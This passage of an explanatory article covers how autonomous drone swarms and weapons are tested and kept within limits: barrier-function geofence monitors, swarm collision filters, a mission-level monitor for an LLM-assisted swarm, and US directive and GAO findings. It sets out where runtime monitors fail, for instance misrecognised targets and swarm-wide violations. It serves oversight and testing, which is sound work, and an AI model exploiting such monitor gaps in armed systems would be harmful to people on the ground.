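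The simulation also let the researchers test cases that are hard to stage in the field. In 60 runs with conflicting, late or unauthorised evidence, the system never started a mission. But they found a timing fault similar to the stale approvals discussed earlier. The software dated a confirmed threat from its confirmation instead of its sighting, so evidence that was already about two seconds old stayed valid for another ten seconds. Borghoff and colleagues ran real autopilot code but modelled the safety circuits in software, so their results can't show that the physical circuits would work.

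### A geofence monitor, step by step

One type of monitor uses a control barrier function, a formula that measures the distance to a limit and restricts how fast a drone may approach it. For a straight geofence, it could work like this:

1. Engineers choose a quantity *h* that is positive inside the limit and zero on it. Here, *h* is the distance to the fence in metres.
2. They decide how fast *h* may fall, for instance by at most 20% of its current value per second. As a formula, d*h*/d*t* ≥ −0.2*h*.
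3. Many times a second, the monitor calculates the highest permitted speed towards the fence. This is 20 metres per second at a distance of 100 metres, 10 at 50 metres and 2 at 10 metres.
4. If the mission software commands a higher speed, the monitor replaces the command with the closest permitted one. It doesn't change commands to fly along the fence or away from it.

The permitted speed falls to zero at the fence, so a drone that starts inside and keeps to the rule can't cross it. Because the formula doesn't depend on how the mission software works, testers don't need to search 3.7 quadrillion states for one in which the software orders a drone over the fence.

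However, the formula works only if the drone can brake as hard as it requires, which in this example is up to 4 metres per second squared. A heavily loaded drone that can brake at only 1 metre per second squared needs 200 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If it starts braking at 100 metres, it will cross the fence at about 14 metres per second, even though the monitor issued the right commands. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) warns about this general problem. In this example, engineers can correct it by changing 20% to 5%, so that the drone starts to slow down at 400 metres, but it then has to fly more slowly in a much wider strip along the fence.

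Some of the best flight evidence comes from a crewed aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 tests on a modified F-16 in September 2024. Because a jet can't stop at a boundary, the safety monitor gradually blended the pilot's commands with a prepared turn. The pilot tried to break limits on position, altitude and g-force. The aircraft stayed within the first two but exceeded the g-force limit by fractions of a g, because its controls responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. Even 14 tests without a violation would rule out only failure rates above about 19%, so most of the confidence in the system has to come from the mathematical proof and from how hard the pilot tried to break the limits. Singletary heads a company that develops this kind of safety software.

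Researchers have run similar monitors on small drones. In *Control Barrier Function Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems with Dual Relative Degree* (2025), a drone was commanded to follow a path that crossed a geofence, and the monitor kept it inside. During one of three flights in *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (2026), the drone briefly came closer to an obstacle than the formula allowed. It avoided a collision by about three centimetres because the designers had added a safety margin.

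There is less evidence from groups of real drones. *Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports an experiment in which a monitor kept five small drones connected as a network. Each calculation took only one or two milliseconds, but the experiment relied on a central computer for the calculations and a motion-capture system for the drones' positions, and a swarm under jamming might have neither.

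### A simulated swarm experiment with 21,088 runs

Horaira also tested a monitor that prevents collisions without a barrier function, in swarms of up to 300 drones. The software on each drone draws a line halfway between that drone and each neighbour, then lets the drone move only to points on its own side, with a buffer for errors in movement. Two neighbours can't touch if both stay on their own sides.

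In one comparison, all 720 runs had collisions without this filter and none did with it. Across all the experiments that used Horaira's own control method with the filter on, drones overlapped in 5 of 21,088 runs, each time by less than 1% of a drone's diameter. The filter made the swarm 14–23% slower to form its shape.

Five overlaps in 21,088 runs is about one run in 4,200, but that average is a poor guide for someone planning to fly a large swarm. Four of the five overlaps happened in swarms of 150 or 300 drones. The fifth happened in a swarm of 34, the standard size in the experiments, when the error in the drones' movements was four times the usual level. A tester who had used only 34 drones in ordinary conditions would have found no overlaps.

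Horaira proved that drones using the filter can't collide as long as each has a safe point to move to. In a dense crowd there may be no such point, and the software then picks the least bad move. All five overlaps occurred in runs where a drone had no safe point. The proof also assumes that drones measure their neighbours' positions exactly, which real sensors can't do. The results are strong for a simulation, but a real swarm would need larger buffers and tests at full size.

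### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

| Limit | What the monitor needs | How well it can enforce the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Geofence and altitude | The drone's position and speed | Well, if the position is right and the drone can brake or turn in time |
| Time window and expiry of approvals | A reliable clock | Very well |
| Distance between drones | The positions of neighbours | Well, except in dense crowds |
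| No-strike list | The target's estimated position | Fairly well, for places on the list |
| Total number of attacks by the swarm | Reports from every drone | Only while the drones can exchange messages, unless each has its own quota |
| Permitted target types | The identity of the object | No better than the recognition software |
| No attack near civilians | The presence of people | Only for people the sensors detect |

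The monitor cannot independently check what type of target an object is. It can block an attack when the recognition software's confidence score for a launcher is below 90%, but the software may give a lorry carrying pipes a score of 97%. A second recognition program using a different sensor could catch some of these mistakes, though it would also be complex and need extensive testing.

Testers should therefore report the two kinds of evidence separately, because a single overall score would hide the difference. They may be able to prove that a swarm will attack only inside the valley and before 09:00, if its position and time data are correct. But they can only estimate statistically whether it will attack launchers and nothing else, and those estimates have the weaknesses described above.

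Checking limits that apply to the whole swarm requires a monitor that combines reports from all the drones. Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric*, simulated a reconnaissance mission in which each vehicle kept to its own limits but the group broke a mission rule. The monitors on individual vehicles did not detect the violation, but a monitor that combined their reports did, and it identified the vehicles involved. When reports were missing, it returned "unknown", whereas a simpler central monitor sometimes wrongly reported no violation. An armed swarm should hold fire when the monitor returns "unknown".

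### What Directive 3000.09 demands of testers

The testing section of the US Department of Defense directive covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so a swarm exempt from senior review must still meet its requirements. Testers must assess the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and repeatedly test its resistance to cyberattack. They must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its AI with new data.

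The directive requires "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". Testers can't write a test for a behaviour they haven't thought of, but they can search for one by simulating thousands of missions with the full number of drones and random delays and losses. Software can then flag every mission in which the group broke a limit or did something that no drone had done alone. The directive doesn't prescribe a method or set a minimum number of drones or trials.

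After the initial operational tests, any change to the weapon must be tested again to check that it hasn't weakened critical safety features. Testers should use simulation and other automated tools whenever feasible. They must also look for new operating states, which are roughly what the example above called modes. The Pentagon's test office directs additional tests for each new or revised state. A change in how the system moves from one state to another "may require" a new operational test of the whole system.

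A drone with six modes has 30 possible changes from one mode to another. Suppose an update allows one that engineers had blocked, from returning to attacking, so that a drone can strike an approved target it passes on the way home. This small change could let a whole group that had left the fight rejoin it. Adding a seventh mode would multiply the possible combinations of modes across 20 drones by about 22. A whole-system test seems the right default for any update that affects when drones attack, since the consequences may appear only when the drones operate as a group.

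The directive requires "sufficient confidence" but sets no numerical pass mark. It has the under secretary for research and engineering oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Other documents may contain such thresholds, but under the directive alone, one programme could stop after 300 clean trials and another after 3,000.

### Testing in practice

In the October 2026 Government Accountability Office (GAO) report described earlier, officials from three of the 10 AI projects surveyed didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. For weapons, the directive relies on monitoring to show when changed conditions call for new tests. Six of the 10 officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, according to KJZZ. That may be a good sign, because a team has to look for risks to find them. The other four answers are harder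 to interpret because some projects were at an early stage.

The Pentagon division that supports responsible AI had filled only three of its 10 posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). In the department's responsible AI plan, 29 of the 64 efforts were still incomplete by April. A council for sharing advice between parts of the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* says the GAO warned that the council could stall again without a charter. The Pentagon agreed to write one and to address the staff shortage, but it had done neither by 22 October.

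GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared the Pentagon's testing policies with the practices of leading companies, such as involving testers early, testing repeatedly with digital models and getting feedback from users throughout. The policies for the programmes that account for most weapons spending largely left these practices out, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*. The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

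The office that oversees operational testing may also shrink. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. In the same year, the Senate committee's draft defence bill would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies. If Congress approved both proposals, the office would have more work and a third of the money. Cheap swarms might then get less scrutiny than large programmes, because the directive requires the office to approve test plans only for major programmes and others it chooses to oversee.

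Less testing leaves soldiers with less information about what their weapons can do, but delay can also harm them, for instance if they have to wait another year for a defence against drones. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in January that moving too slowly on military AI was riskier than "imperfect alignment". Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that good testing helps operators understand a system's strengths and limitations, which they need to decide when to use it.

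### The proposed incident repository

The repository of failures and near misses proposed in the Senate committee's draft could provide evidence about failures so rare that studying them in a test programme would be impractical. If ten units each flew 30 swarm missions a month, they would complete 3,600 missions in a year, in real weather and against a real enemy.

To measure how often a swarm breaks its limits, units would have to report every mission, including the uneventful ones. Five reported fence crossings mean a failure rate of 5% if the swarm flew 100 missions, but 0.05% if it flew 10,000. Each report would also have to give the number of drones, the software version and whether the link was working.

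The repository should also record how often runtime monitors intervene. When a monitor stops a drone at the geofence, nobody is hurt, but the mission software would have flown the drone across it. If this happened in 1 mission in 100 before an update and 1 in 10 afterwards, testers would have good reason to ground the swarm before a drone crossed. Strikes on the wrong target would be much harder to count, because a unit that reports destroying a launcher may never learn that it hit a lorry instead.
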